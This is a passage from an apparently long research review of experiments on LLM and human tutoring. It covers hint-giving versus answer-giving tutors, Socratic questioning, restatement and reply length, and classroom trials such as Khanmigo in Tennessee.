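The Turkish experiment comes close to answering this question, but it can't isolate the effect of withholding answers because GPT Tutor also had the teachers' solutions and advice, which GPT Base lacked. Either difference could have prevented the harm. No group in that experiment had a chatbot that reliably gave correct answers on request, which is roughly what students have today. Liu and colleagues gave students such a chatbot, but they had no group whose assistant gave only hints.

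People in the repeat fractions experiment reported how they had used the assistant. The 61% who mostly asked for answers later solved 65% of the problems alone. The 27% who asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, almost the same as the control group's 77%. But people chose how to use the assistant, so the gap between these two groups may reflect differences between the people rather than the kind of help they got. The 12% who said they hadn't used the assistant solved 89%, well above the control group, which had also worked without help. AI help can't explain that gap, so it must come from the kind of people who ignored the assistant, or from chance, as there were only 37 of them. All the groups had similar pretest scores, but the pretest was just three easy fractions.

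The logic-puzzle study, *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, avoids this problem because it set the price of help at random. People with cheap help asked for it 6.67 times on average, compared with 3.33 times for people with expensive help. The reward rate, the study's measure of unaided performance, rose by 1.32 for people with cheap help, 1.66 for people with expensive help, and 1.95 for people with no AI. More help went with less improvement, as the over-scaffolding idea predicts, but chance could explain all these differences, including the one in the number of requests.

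The clearest test of graded help involved lecture notes. Chen, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *More AI Assistance Reduces Cognitive Engagement*, recruited 30 people at the University of Michigan who found note-taking difficult. Each watched three lecture videos of about nine minutes, with a different level of AI support for each:

- Minimal support was a running transcript, cut into blocks that people could drag into their notes.
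- Intermediate support was a short summary of each few sentences, about every 15 seconds.
- Automated support was a set of finished, structured notes, every one to two minutes.

People then answered five questions from memory. They averaged 13.9 points after intermediate support, about 11.9 after minimal support and 10.3 after automated support. When they could revise their answers with their notes open, people with automated notes still scored lowest, even though their notes were nearly twice as long as the others, which should have helped them.

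Intermediate summaries may have worked because they left people something to do. People edited 40% of the summaries they put in their notes and only 8% of the automated ones. Some said they had zoned out while the finished notes appeared. With the transcript, people had too much to do, since they had to read, edit and listen at once.

The assistance dilemma predicts this pattern, but the study had 30 participants, tested them immediately, and had no group that worked without AI. The levels of help also differed in timing, so the summaries may have done well partly because they arrived while the lecturer was still on the same point. A note-taker can also ignore the AI's notes and keep listening, whereas a student who has read the answer to an equation can't go back to solving it.

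The participants liked the automated notes best. They rated the notes easy to use and high in quality, and were more willing to use them again than the transcript.

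## Do students learn more from tutors that withhold the answer?

GPT Tutor, which was told to withhold full solutions, avoided the harm caused by the plain chatbot but did not detectably improve exam scores. Several newer experiments have found gains from tutors that ask questions or give one step at a time. Most of these gains are small or uncertain, and the tutors did more than withhold answers. For example, some also made students try the problem again.

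### A tutor that steps in after each mistake

For the Carnegie Mellon experiment, Asher and colleagues recruited 400 American adults online who had got a screening question wrong. The question was about a farmer with 200 feet of fencing for a rectangular enclosure beside a river, where the side along the river needs no fence. Participants had to write an equation relating the two side lengths, such as x + 2y = 200. The researchers excluded another 470 people who answered correctly.

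Participants then practised on three fencing problems. The first fence had a gate, the second had internal dividers, and the third used materials with different prices per foot. After each attempt, they got one of four kinds of feedback, which the researchers had assigned at random:

- Correct answer only.
- A generic explanation, which added a pre-written account of why the answer is right and a labelled diagram.
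- A personalised explanation, which added two or three sentences by an LLM about the participant's own error.
- Socratic tutoring, a chat in which an LLM asked questions until the participant got the equation right.

The Socratic tutor ran on Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash. Its prompt included the correct equation and instructions to ask guiding questions without giving the answer. An ordinary program, rather than the LLM, checked whether each equation was right. If a participant still had no correct equation after six replies, the next reply gave the answer and explained it step by step.

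In one chat, the problem was about a dog yard with 500 feet of fencing and a 10-foot gate in one side of length x. The participant began with x + 2y = 500. The tutor asked what the perimeter would be without a gate, and the participant wrote 2x + 2y = 500. The tutor then asked how the gate changed the amount of fencing. The participant said that the side with the gate needed no fence, and went back to x + 2y = 500. The tutor asked whether the gate took up the whole side or just ten feet of it, and how to write that side's length after subtracting the ten feet. The participant then wrote the correct equation, 2x + 2y − 10 = 500.

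The first equation alone didn't show why the participant had left out an x. The reason only became clear in the chat, so an LLM writing a personalised explanation straight after the first attempt would have had to guess it.

The tutor coached participants to a correct answer after 131 of their 206 errors (64%). Everyone then took a five-question test without help. Three questions were harder versions of the practice problems, such as a fence with two gates. One asked for a missing side, which the screening question had tested but the practice hadn't covered. The last combined two missing sides, a gate and two prices. The table shows the average share of the available points earned.

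| Feedback | Practised types | Missing side | Combined question | Minutes of practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer only | 41% | 66% | 46% | 6.8 |
| Generic explanation | 48% | 64% | 41% | 6.8 |
| Personalised explanation | 42% | 60% | 36% | 7.3 |
| Socratic tutoring | 54% | 66% | 42% | 13.3 |

Asher and colleagues had predicted that Socratic tutoring would bring no benefit, but on the practised types, the Socratic group scored 9 points above the average of the two explanation groups. This effect of 0.24 SD is enough to move an average participant to about the 60th percentile. The evidence for it is weak (p = 0.048), and the implied confidence interval runs from about zero to almost 0.5 SD.

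On the other two questions, the Socratic group did not score significantly higher than the explanation groups. But each result comes from a single question and is compatible with anything from a loss of about 0.2 SD to a gain of about 0.3 SD, so the experiment can't rule out that the tutor helped as much on these questions as on the practised types.

Personalised explanations did not detectably improve on generic ones, and neither kind reliably worked better than showing only the correct answer. Asher and colleagues suggest that beginners may learn as much from comparing their answer with the right one as from reading why it is right. The personalised text may also have been redundant, because it was added to the generic explanation.

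Although the chats nearly doubled practice time, participants found them less frustrating than the explanations (by 0.39 SD) and less of a burden. The researchers had expected the chats to be more of a burden.

### Results from schools and universities

The British trial in *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* tested Socratic tutoring on 165 pupils aged 13 to 15, in five schools that use the maths platform Eedi. When a pupil got the first question of a unit wrong, the platform offered either a pre-written hint about that mistake or a chat with a tutor. The trial randomly assigned pupils to hints or chats, and randomly assigned each chat to a human tutor or Google's LearnLM. LearnLM was instructed to ask questions that would help pupils find their own mistakes. A human tutor checked every LearnLM message before sending it, and approved about three quarters of them after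 changing at most two characters.

| Help after a wrong answer | Same question, second try | At least one question on the topic right after the help | First question of the next topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-written hint | 65.4% | 86.8% | 56.2% |
| Human tutor | 91.2% | 94.9% | 60.7% |
| LearnLM, supervised | 93.0% | 95.4% | 66.2% |
| Guessing | 33.3% | 66.7% | 25.0% |

Pupils tutored by LearnLM outscored those given the hint by 28 points on the second try but by only 10 on the next topic. The second try is weak evidence of learning, because pupils may have remembered which option to pick. The 10-point lead is better evidence, because nobody had tutored the pupils on that question. LearnLM's lead over the human tutors is less certain, with a credible interval from −1.4 to +12.4 points. A person checked LearnLM's messages, so we don't know how LearnLM would have done without supervision.

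A Harvard experiment from autumn 2023 found a larger effect. According to the Harvard Gazette's *Professor tailored AI tutor to physics course. Engagement doubled* (2024), 194 physics students each had one lesson in class and one at home with an AI tutor, in consecutive weeks. Half started with the class and half with the tutor. They averaged 4.4 on a test of the material after the AI lessons and 3.6 after the classes, and their gains over the pretest were about twice as large after the AI lessons. Gregory Kestin and Kelly Miller, who led the study, published it with three colleagues in 2025 as *AI Tutoring Outperforms In-Class Active Learning*.

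KQED's *An AI Tutor Helped Harvard Students Learn More Physics in Less Time* explains that the AI tutor was told to write no more than a few sentences, give away one step at a time and encourage students to try before it revealed the answer. It also had the correct solutions, the same activities as the class and feedback notes Kestin had prepared. The classes were a tough comparison, because students worked on problems together and got feedback instead of listening to a lecture. So a tutor can give a lot of structured help and still teach well, at least when Harvard students are meeting a topic for the first time and staff supervise the sessions over Zoom.

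The experiment can't show whether withholding the full solution helped, because no group had a tutor that gave it. The Center for Engaged Learning, which recommends the study, points out that it was designed to isolate the medium of teaching. Students with the tutor could also work at their own pace and get individual feedback, which the researchers consider advantages. A tutor that gave full solutions might have done just as well.

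*Reflective Dialogue or Prompt Refinement?* (Brender, El-Hamamsy and colleagues, 2026) compared two AI tutors in a graduate robotics course at EPFL, a Swiss university. Both ran on GPT-5 and had access to the course materials. The Socratic tutor replied with open-ended questions and gave no direct solutions. The prompt tutor answered requests it judged good enough. If a request was vague or only asked for a solution, it first suggested two better versions. The researchers randomly assigned students to a tutor, and 66 of them attended the last of three programming sessions spread over six weeks.

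In the first session, the Socratic group did 0.8 SD worse on the programming tasks and learned no more than the other group. By the third session, the two groups did equally well on the tasks, and the Socratic group gained 0.72 SD more between pretest and posttest (p = 0.01).

Most of that advantage came from the Socratic group's low start. The group was 0.52 SD behind on the third pretest and, by the study's estimates, about 0.20 SD ahead on the posttest. If its low pretest score was partly due to chance, it would have caught up somewhat with any tutor. The pretest also used open questions, while the posttest was mostly multiple-choice.

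For the three-week project that followed, students could use a chatbot without either kind of tutoring, and 52 did. Of the 29 who had used the Socratic tutor, 13 mainly asked questions aimed at understanding, compared with 4 of the 23 who had used the prompt tutor. Project groups with more students who mainly asked such questions did better on an oral exam than groups with more students who mainly asked for debugging help.

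If this result holds up, Socratic tutoring may improve how students use ordinary chatbots, which matters because nobody can stop them from using one. But the numbers are small, the students chose whether to use the chatbot, and the two groups had written similar kinds of prompts during the third session. The exam results are also only correlational.

### Which feature did the work?

Most of these tutors encouraged or required students to make an attempt first and dealt with one step at a time. Some also sent them back to the same problem.

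Requiring an attempt can't explain the Socratic group's lead at Carnegie Mellon, because all four groups attempted each problem before they got any feedback. Asher and colleagues argue that any tutor that lets students get help before they try should undermine learning. This seems too strong, at least for learning new material. The Middlebury students could use ChatGPT from the start and learned more than students without it. In *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025) gave 334 university students a textbook alone, a tutor they could use only after reading on their own, or an unrestricted tutor. They found that tutoring improved learning and did not displace reading.

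Guiding students one step at a time isn't enough either, since GPT Tutor did that too. One difference is that GPT Tutor waited for students to write to it, while the Carnegie Mellon tutor opened a chat after every attempt. In the Khan Academy trial, students used the AI tutor in only 17% of the sessions where they made errors.

Asher and colleagues put most weight on retrying the problem, because only the Socratic group could try again and succeed. Within that group, each corrected error was associated with a score 0.41 SD higher on the practised problem types, after adjusting for how many problems participants solved on the first attempt. But participants whom a tutor can coach to the right answer may already have been closer to understanding it. If retrying is what matters, a simpler program could provide it for less than the chats, which cost about 12 cents per participant. Asher and colleagues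 note that making students retry until they are correct requires no generative AI.

Two school experiments suggest that retrying is only part of the explanation. In the British trial, pupils who got a hint also retried the same question, but still did worse on the next topic than pupils who had talked to a tutor.

The other experiment, reported in *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026), tested a stricter rule on more than 6,000 middle-school students in Tennessee. It randomized which students had to answer three questions in a row correctly before moving on and, separately, which students got an AI tutor that avoided direct answers. Students without the tutor still had videos, feedback and worked solutions.

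The three-in-a-row rule made students practise more. In the first exercise they completed 4.6 more questions, and the share who got three in a row rose by 29 percentage points. But the rule alone brought no clear gain on a test a week later. Among students under the rule, those with the AI tutor scored about 3 points higher than those without it on the test question that matched their first exercise, but about the same on the question from a topic they hadn't practised. The 3-point gain was marginally significant, though it was about as large as the effect of practising the topic at all. FutureEd quotes Oreopoulos as seeing "at least some hints" that the tutor was better than no AI.

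The tutor may have helped by changing what students did after a mistake. Students who had the tutor were more likely to get their next attempt right, but they took longer and completed about one fewer question in the first exercise.

There is less evidence about withholding itself. *Adaptive Scaffolding Needs Contingency* (Hou, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier study that compared an unrestricted assistant with a tutor that wasn't allowed to write code. Both raised task scores compared with no AI, but neither raised knowledge gains. Adak and colleagues cite Schmucker et al. (2024), whose conversational tutor engaged students more than reading did but brought no significant short-term learning advantage.

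### When students want the answer

The Carnegie Mellon participants liked their Socratic tutor, but the EPFL students rated theirs as less useful for learning than the prompt tutor. The difference may come from what each tutor was compared with. At Carnegie Mellon, the other groups got a correction and moved on, so nobody in the study had an easier tutor to compare it with. The EPFL students with the Socratic tutor never got a direct solution, while those with the prompt tutor could get an answer by improving their request. They could also skip the work of improving it, and pasted in 17 of 35 suggested prompts unchanged.

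Students often avoid strict tutors when they can. Hou and colleagues cite a study in which half of 885 students switched off a tutor's restrictions when they had the option. In another study, pupils whose tutor only asked questions went from doing the minimum to refusing to work.

Their own experiment had 131 adults do three Python tasks, each with a different tutor. One tutor gave answers on request, one only asked questions, and a compromise called CoMeT gave more help when the learner was stuck. Suppose the program has to apply a surcharge and a discount, and the learner can't decide which comes first. CoMeT first points to where the answer can be found. If this doesn't help, it asks a narrower question with a hint, then offers a contrasting case. If the learner is still stuck, it settles that one decision and moves on. As soon as the learner resolves a difficulty, CoMeT goes back to the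 lightest kind of help.

CoMeT frustrated learners less than the question-only tutor did. It also gave away the full answer less often, in one session in sixteen compared with one in six, even though the question-only tutor was designed never to give answers. The experiment compared how much learners had to decide for themselves, what they handed over to the tutor and how frustrated they were, so the results don't show whether CoMeT's learners learned more.

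The six-reply limit at Carnegie Mellon is a simpler form of the same idea, and may partly explain why participants weren't more frustrated. It also protects students who are completely lost, who would otherwise keep getting smaller questions they can't answer.

### Can a chain of questions be too much help?

A tutor can do most of the thinking in a problem without stating the answer. In the dog-yard chat, the tutor decided the participant should start with a plain rectangle and deal with the gate afterwards. In its last question, the tutor brought up subtracting the ten feet, which left the participant little to do except write "− 10". That question was close to a near-answer hint. But the chat also exposed the participant's belief that a gate removes a whole side, and the participant did some real thinking to correct it.

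Someone who practises this way gets better at answering the smaller questions but may not learn to come up with them. For the combined question on the test, participants had to notice the two missing sides, the gate and the prices on their own, and handle each in turn. If so, a tutor that always breaks up the problem should help with the practised types but not with the combined question, which matches the pattern in the table.

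But the pattern has other possible explanations. One short session may be too little to affect performance on a question that combines so much, whatever the feedback. The combined question included missing sides, which the practice never taught, and a single question may not detect a real gain. None of the four kinds of feedback had participants practice breaking up a problem while the tutor gradually reduced its support, so the experiment can't show whether that would have worked better.

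Whether the questions are too much help also depends on the student. The Carnegie Mellon participants had all failed the screening question, and the tutor questioned them only after an error, so they were much more likely to need help than the TutorMoments child who had said they didn't need it. Asher and colleagues expect Socratic tutoring to add little on problems that students can solve alone.

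In the British trial, the supervising tutors often thought LearnLM's questions went on too long. Of their edits to its messages, 44% changed the pace to avoid exasperating the pupil. One tutor said LearnLM asked pupils who already had the right answer to explain it, and that a typical reply was "No, I've got it. I know what I'm doing. Can I go now?" Asking for an explanation pushes for rigour rather than over-scaffolding, but pupils won't gain much from it if they have stopped listening.

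A better tutor might ask fewer questions as the student improves. The Carnegie Mellon tutor's instructions were the same for the third problem as for the first, so any reduction in its help depended on the model. A tutor could instead split up the first problem for the student, ask only how the fence in the second differs from a plain rectangle, and give no help on the third until the student has tried it twice. A test a week later with several combined questions would show whether students had learned to split up problems themselves.

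## What do restatement and long explanations do to learning?

People also complain that LLM tutors write too much and repeat themselves. A restatement doesn't reveal a new step, so it won't show up in measures of how much of the solution a tutor gives away. But students learn by recalling, summarising and explaining, and a tutor that keeps restating things may do this for them.

### Four kinds of restatement

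Suppose the student working on 3(x + 2) = 21 has just typed that she divided by 3 and got x + 2 = 7. The tutor could restate four things.

| What the tutor restates | Example | When it helps | What it may take over |
|---|---|---|---|
| The problem | "You want the number that makes 3(x + 2) equal 21." | She has misread the question, or the new wording gives her a better picture of it, such as three equal groups that make 21 | Working out what the question asks |
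| Her answer | "So you divided both sides by 3, which leaves x + 2 = 7." | Her message was muddled, and the tutor needs to check what she meant | Recalling her own result and using it in the next step |
| An earlier explanation | "Remember, dividing by 3 undoes multiplying by 3." | She didn't follow it before, and the tutor now adds a drawing or an example | Recalling the idea, or explaining it herself |
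| The whole chat, as a closing summary | "You divided to free the bracket, then subtracted 2." | The chat was long and included several wrong turns | Deciding what mattered |

The tutor could often ask the student to restate the explanation herself, for instance by asking what she would do first with a similar equation. That won't work if she never understood the explanation, because she has nothing to recall.

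### Do LLM tutors repeat themselves more than people do?

*Comparing Behavioral Patterns of LLM and Human Tutors* (Kucheria, Sawhney and Hellas, 2025) compares how often human tutors and three LLMs gave hints, asked questions, corrected errors or confirmed answers. The study used chats in which 77 English speakers learned Italian prepositional phrases. Three human tutors had written a reply to each student message, and the researchers gave the same conversations to the LLMs.

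Hints made up about 45% of the actions of both humans and LLMs, but the LLMs packed more into each reply.

| Tutor | Replies with one action | Replies with two actions | Corrections, as a share of all actions | Questions, as a share of all actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human tutors | 71.8% | 24.6% | 20.3% | 21.5% |
| GPT-4o | 31.5% | 64.7% | 28.7% | 7.3% |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 | 42.8% | 54.9% | 29.4% | 6.8% |

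The third model, Llama 3.1, combined two actions in 82.3% of its replies, though its mix of corrections and questions was closer to the human one.

A reply with two actions can be short. A tutor can confirm an answer and give a hint in ten words. The human replies averaged 10 words, but Kucheria and colleagues don't give word counts for the models. Their prompt asked each model to list its "action types" alongside its reply, which may have encouraged it to use more than one. The human tutors were crowdworkers, so professional teachers might behave differently.

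Abdulsalam and Aroyehun (2025), in *Large Language Models Approach Expert Pedagogical Quality in Math Tutoring*, did compare length. They used 296 maths dialogues in which a student had made a mistake, with replies from an expert tutor and seven LLMs. The LLMs wrote longer replies than the expert, but restated the student's words less. (In one place Abdulsalam and Aroyehun write that the models restated more, but the scores they describe there are lower for every model.)

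Human raters scored how well each reply identified the mistake, located it, gave guidance and told the student what to do next. Replies that restated more of what the student wrote scored higher, and length made no detectable difference. The link between restating and higher scores is partly built into the scoring, because it's hard to point to a mistake without repeating some of the student's work. The ratings also don't measure whether anyone learned from the replies, and the models, which included GPT-4, are now old.

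Neither study looked at repetition over a whole conversation. For *TeachLM*, Perczel, Chow and Demszky (2025) held dozens of conversations with the study modes of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. They found that the models were wordy and typically responded to a confused student by rephrasing the problem without finding out why the student was confused. However, these were informal tests, and two of the three researchers work for Polygence, a tutoring company that was training its own model. There is therefore better evidence that LLM tutors write long replies than that they restate more than people do.

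### Restating what the student said

Jordan, Albacete and Katz (2015), in *Exploring the Effects of Redundancy within a Tutorial Dialogue System*, randomly assigned 168 high school students to one of two versions of a physics tutor that used pre-written dialogues. One version restated a student's correct answers about 20 times on average, and the other less than once.

In one dialogue, the student said that nothing was touching an arrow in flight. The first version agreed and said that since nothing was touching the arrow, no contact force acted on it. The second version agreed and said only that no contact force acted on it.

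Students gained about one point on a 21-question test with or without restatement, with no significant difference between the two groups. But the effect of restatement depended on what students already knew. Those who scored below about 35% on the pretest tended to gain more with restatement, and those who scored above that gained more without it. This pattern was statistically significant for the test as a whole (p = 0.04) and for questions answered in students' own words (p = 0.01), but not for multiple-choice questions.

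Restatement may hinder learning through the redundancy effect, a finding from cognitive load research that people can learn less when material repeats what they already have. In a typical experiment, some learners study a diagram that makes sense by itself, and others study the same diagram with text that describes it. Those who see only the diagram do better. Reading the text uses working memory but adds no new information. As with worked examples, beginners may still need the extra help.

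Jordan and colleagues also suggest that when a tutor leaves out the student's earlier answer, a stronger student has to supply the missing link herself. They cite reading research in which texts that spelled out every inference suited readers who knew little about the subject, while readers who knew more did better with gaps to fill. They are unsure how well either explanation fits a tutoring dialogue, because the student had just stated the missing fact.

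Two earlier trials of the same tutor had mixed results. Among 62 undergraduates, the amount of restatement made no significant difference, though the group that got less gained slightly more. Among 88 high school students, those who got more restatement gained 2.5 points and those who got less gained 1.0 (p < 0.04). Jordan and colleagues think this fits their main result, because the undergraduates knew more physics and most of the high school students came from a school with low pretest scores. But neither trial found a significant interaction with prior knowledge, and the three studies used different tests.

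Most of these restatements also led to a conclusion, as with the arrow. A chatbot that begins every reply with "Great, so you divided both sides by 3" usually doesn't add one. Jordan and colleagues expect plain repetition to do little for long-term memory, and they didn't expect the few plain repetitions in their tutor to affect learning. The main drawback of this habit may just be that students have more to read.

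### When tutors stopped explaining

*Learning from human tutoring* (Chi, Siler and colleagues, 2001) is the best-known study of tutors who explain less. Its eleven tutors were nursing and biology students with no training in tutoring. Each helped an eighth-grader through an 86-sentence text about the circulatory system, one sentence at a time, and could teach however they liked.

The tutors made an average of 621 statements in a 1.8-hour session. Of these, 327 were explanations, although students asked only 14 questions. For about a third of the sentences, a tutor started explaining as soon as the student turned the page. More than half of the explanation statements (54%) repeated or elaborated on the text. On average, students heard the content of the text twice more after reading it.

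A week later, the same tutors each taught a different eighth-grader. This time the researchers told them not to explain or give feedback, and to use prompts such as "Could you explain or put this in your own words?"

| Average per student | Tutors taught freely | Tutors mainly prompted |
|---|---|---|
| Tutor's statements | 621 | 178 |
| Tutor's explanations | 327 | 7 |
| Student's statements | 206 | 375 |
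| Score on questions the text answers directly | 64% | 65% |
| Score on questions that need several sentences combined | 45% | 46% |
| Score on harder inference questions | 35% | 33% |
| Score on health questions that go beyond the text | 31% | 41% |

The tutors had almost entirely stopped explaining, and the students seemed to learn about as much. None of the differences in scores was significant, and the sessions took the same amount of time.

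The explanations did help with the specific facts they contained. In the first study, tutors happened to give away the answers to some of the test questions, and their students earned 75% of the points on those, compared with 44% for students who had only been prompted. The two groups had similar totals, so the prompted students must have done better on other questions. Chi and colleagues think this is because they had worked out more for themselves.

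The study had eleven students in each condition, so it could easily have missed a moderate difference. The researchers also didn't assign students at random, and the tutors had already practised on the same text. No group read the text without a tutor, so the study can't show how much either kind of tutoring added.

The tutors in the second study still gave plenty of help, making about 100 scaffolding moves per session, such as hints and leading questions, compared with 31 when they taught freely. Their students also had a well-written text and read aloud from it far more often. A student who asks a chatbot about a new topic may have no text, so a chatbot that doesn't explain the topic could leave her with nothing to work from.

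The timing of an explanation may matter too. VanLehn, Siler and colleagues (2003), in *Why Do Only Some Events Cause Learning During Human Tutoring?*, analysed about 125 hours of physics tutoring by experts. Students rarely learned unless they had first got stuck, whatever explanation the tutor gave. Once they were stuck, explanations were sometimes associated with learning. A chatbot that explains the whole method in its first reply may therefore do so before the student is ready to use the explanation.

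Chi and colleagues' results also cast doubt on asking "Does that make sense?" after an explanation. In the first study, students who commented more on their own understanding without being asked did better on the harder questions (correlations of about 0.8). Their replies to questions such as "Are you following?" had no such link with scores. These are correlations among eleven students, but they suggest a tutor would learn more about a student's understanding by asking the student to use the idea.

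### Getting the student to explain

Self-explanation means explaining a text or a solution to oneself, including why each step works. Chi and three colleagues tested it in 1994 with a similar text about the circulatory system. An experimenter prompted 14 students to explain each sentence as they read, while 10 others read the text twice. The students who explained scored 0.37 SD higher, and their advantage was largest on the hardest questions. Many later studies have also found a benefit.

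Ready-made explanations may not have the same effect as explaining the material to oneself. LearnLab's *Hausmann Study* compared the two. In its preliminary results, students who received explanations learned no more than students who received none and only paraphrased the material. If these results hold, asking a student to repeat something in her own words may not be enough either, and she may also have to say why it is true.

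Explaining takes time that students could spend on more problems. *Practice Less, Explain More* tested whether explaining is worth that time when an LLM gives the feedback. As Chen describes in *When and How Does LLM Support Help Learning?* (2026), 92 adults recruited online practised calculus for an hour. One group only solved problems, another also chose explanations from a menu, and the third wrote its own. An LLM rated the written explanations red, yellow or green and supplied a corrective explanation after two poor attempts in a row.

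In *Practice Less, Explain More* (2026), people who wrote explanations finished 17 problems on average, while those who only solved problems finished 59. Both groups' scores still rose by about 9 points. The explainers also scored 11.9 points higher (0.44 SD, p = 0.03) at explaining why certain new problems couldn't be solved with the information given. Choosing explanations from a menu brought no clear benefit.

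Much of the advantage may come from practice at writing explanations, since an LLM scored those answers too. When people only had to identify which problems lacked information, the explainers' lead was smaller and could have been chance (p = 0.18). The experiment still shows that people can do far fewer problems without learning less if they spend the time explaining. It doesn't show what the LLM's feedback added, because no group wrote explanations without it.

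Students' share of the conversation may be a rough sign of how much of this work they do. VanLehn et al. mention several studies of typed physics tutoring in which students who wrote more words per message learned more, though this may be because stronger students write more.

### Long replies to confused students

Sharmin, Abrar and colleagues (2026), in *Micro-Level AI Feedback Features and Student Responses in Consecutive LLM Tutoring Interactions*, studied the length of chatbot replies in StudyChat, a record of university students using a plain chatbot in an AI course. They found 1,718 points where a student still showed confusion after a reply, for example by asking the same question again. They then checked how the chatbot's next reply related to what the student wrote afterwards.

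The chatbot's replies at these points averaged 442 words. After the shortest quarter of replies, 16% of students showed understanding in their next message and 21% were still confused. After the longest quarter, 6% showed understanding and 30% were still confused. Each extra 100 words was associated with 20% lower odds that the student showed understanding.

Students showed understanding after 21% of replies that contained an analogy, a comparison or an example, and after 11% of other replies. The link remained when the researchers adjusted for length. Only 5% of the replies had any of these features. Encouragement and sympathy made no detectable difference. This supports the idea that repeating an explanation is most useful when the tutor finds a new way to present it.

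However, difficult questions probably lead to both longer replies and longer-lasting confusion, so the length itself may not prolong the confusion. Sharmin and colleagues also counted students as understanding if they moved on to a new topic without showing confusion, and some of those students may have given up. The researchers call for experiments that vary length and examples separately.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Passive Consumption to Active Interaction*, tried to get students to engage with a tutor's replies without shortening them. Eight computer science PhD students each studied two proofs in number theory with a tutor built on GPT-5.2. For one proof, the tutor's hints and explanations were hidden under a layer that the student scratched off with the mouse, as on a lottery ticket. For the other, they appeared as ordinary text.

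Participants averaged 80.0% on a ten-question quiz with the scratch-off version and 77.5% with plain text. The difference is a quarter of a question per person, which could easily be chance with eight people. Participants said the scratch-off version helped them focus, and they preferred it to a standard chatbot, though perhaps partly because it was new. They took the quizzes straight after studying, and they were PhD students, who are much better at reading proofs than most people who need a tutor. Chen and colleagues can't tell whether scratching made participants think more or just read more slowly.

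### How much of this evidence comes from LLM tutors?

No published experiment seems to have randomly assigned students to LLM tutors that differed only in reply length, repetition or whether they ended with a summary. The closest is the Carnegie Mellon experiment, where adding a few personalised sentences to an explanation didn't detectably change test scores. This suggests that extra text often does little good, but not that it does harm. The StudyChat result links long replies to confusion, but reply length wasn't randomly assigned.

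The rest of the case against restatement is inferred from evidence about people and older software. The best-supported part is that students who explain the material themselves can learn as much as students who listen to a tutor, or more. This has held for students with human tutors, for people studying alone and, in one experiment, for people getting feedback from an LLM. It is a good reason for a tutor to ask the student for an explanation before repeating its own, at least when the student has something to base it on.

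The claim that restating harms learning is much weaker. In the main randomised test, restating made no difference on average and seemed to help the students who knew least. Telling an LLM tutor never to restate anything might therefore make it worse for those students.

Closing summaries have the least evidence. The argument against them rests mostly on experiments in which people remembered more after recalling material than after rereading it, and on the small Michigan study in which people with finished AI notes remembered the least. A tutor could ask the student for the summary and then correct it, but nobody seems to have tested whether students learn more this way than from a summary the tutor writes.

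## What happened when AI tutors were used in real courses?

In most of the experiments described so far, researchers decided when students would use a tutor and for how long. Over a school year or university term, students decide much of this themselves. They can ignore the tutor's questions, demand the answer or never open the chat.

### Do students answer the tutor's questions?

Neagu and colleagues measured student uptake, or how much a student answers the tutor's questions and tries the steps it proposes. They scored 9,490 chats from nine datasets, though the counts in their results table add up to 9,098. Researchers built four of the datasets to show what good tutoring looks like, often with language models playing the student. The other five come from chatbots that real students used for their own work. Developers told three of these chatbots to guide students without giving the answer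 and gave the other two no teaching instructions.

A language model, GPT-5-mini, rated every exchange from 1 to 5 on two scales:

- Chatbot scaffolding is high when the tutor keeps back the answer, responds to the student's particular mistake, asks guiding questions, gives small hints and stays on topic.
- Student uptake is high when the student answers the tutor's question or tries the step it suggested. It is low when the student demands the answer or takes the chat somewhere else.

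A chat's score is the average over its exchanges. For uptake, the researchers convert the average m to a scale from −1 to +1, which amounts to (m − 3) / 2. Suppose GPT-5-mini scores a student's answers to the tutor's first two questions 5 and 4, then scores two requests for the answer 2 and 1. The average is 3, so the uptake score is 0, which means neither the tutor nor the student was steering overall.

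| Dataset | What the chats are | Scaffolding (1 to 5) | Uptake (−1 to +1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MathDial | Human tutors with simulated maths students | 3.70 | 0.75 |
| MathTutorBench | Human tutors with a mix of real and simulated maths students | 3.97 | 0.80 |
| QATD2k | Human tutors with real maths pupils | 3.02 | 0.76 |
| PATS | Simulated tutors and pupils, literacy | 3.60 | 0.59 |
| CoMTA | Khan Academy's AI tutor, selected chats | 4.05 | 0.68 |
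| RECIPE4U | Guiding chatbot for university English writing | 2.43 | 0.36 |
| StemChat | Guiding chatbot on a university self-study site | 2.86 | 0.30 |
| StudyChat | Plain chatbot in a university computing course | 1.67 | −0.02 |
| MathsChat | Plain chatbot with university maths materials | 1.41 | −0.07 |

The students in the first four datasets were much more cooperative than most students using a chatbot for their own work. Among the datasets from real chatbots, only CoMTA has such cooperative students, but Khan Academy chose those chats as examples of effective use. A developer who tests a tutor only on benchmark chats will therefore learn little about how it handles uncooperative students.

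Among the real chatbots, chats with more scaffolding tended to have more uptake, but the correlations were weak (0.35 for the guiding chatbots and 0.31 for the plain ones). Part of the difference between the two kinds of chatbot comes from how uptake is defined. A plain chatbot rarely asks anything, so its students have little to take up, and a score near zero doesn't mean they refused guidance. The ratings are also rough. Two people checked the uptake scores of 282 chats and agreed with 79% of them, but they could see the model's score, which makes agreeing easier.

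Neagu and colleagues argue that bypassing a tutor's questions is not always bad. It may be executive help-seeking, where a student wants the answer just to finish the task. But a student who has been stuck for hours may need the answer to continue, and another guiding question would only frustrate her. A student who steers the chat towards the part she doesn't understand may be judging her own needs well, even though this lowers her uptake score. Students also left chats and came back much later with a different topic.

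The argument is plausible, but Neagu and colleagues had no test scores, so they can't tell how often bypassing was sensible and how often it was a way to avoid thinking. High uptake isn't proof of learning either, because a student who fills in every blank in a chain of near-answer hints would score close to +1.

When a trial in a real course finds no gain, the tutor may have given too much help, students may hardly have used it, it may have taken time from other study, or the school may have implemented it badly.

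### Khanmigo in Tennessee

The most detailed evidence comes from a trial of Khanmigo, the Khan Academy tutor that guides students without giving answers. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) followed 18 middle schools in Hamilton County, Tennessee, for two school years. Students below grade level there already attend a daily remedial maths block of 25 to 40 minutes. In each school, the researchers randomly chose one or two of the three grades to spend this block on Khan Academy, with exercises matched to each student's test scores and Khanmigo one click away.

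The remaining grades continued their usual remedial lessons. In 14 of the schools, these already included other practice software without a chatbot.

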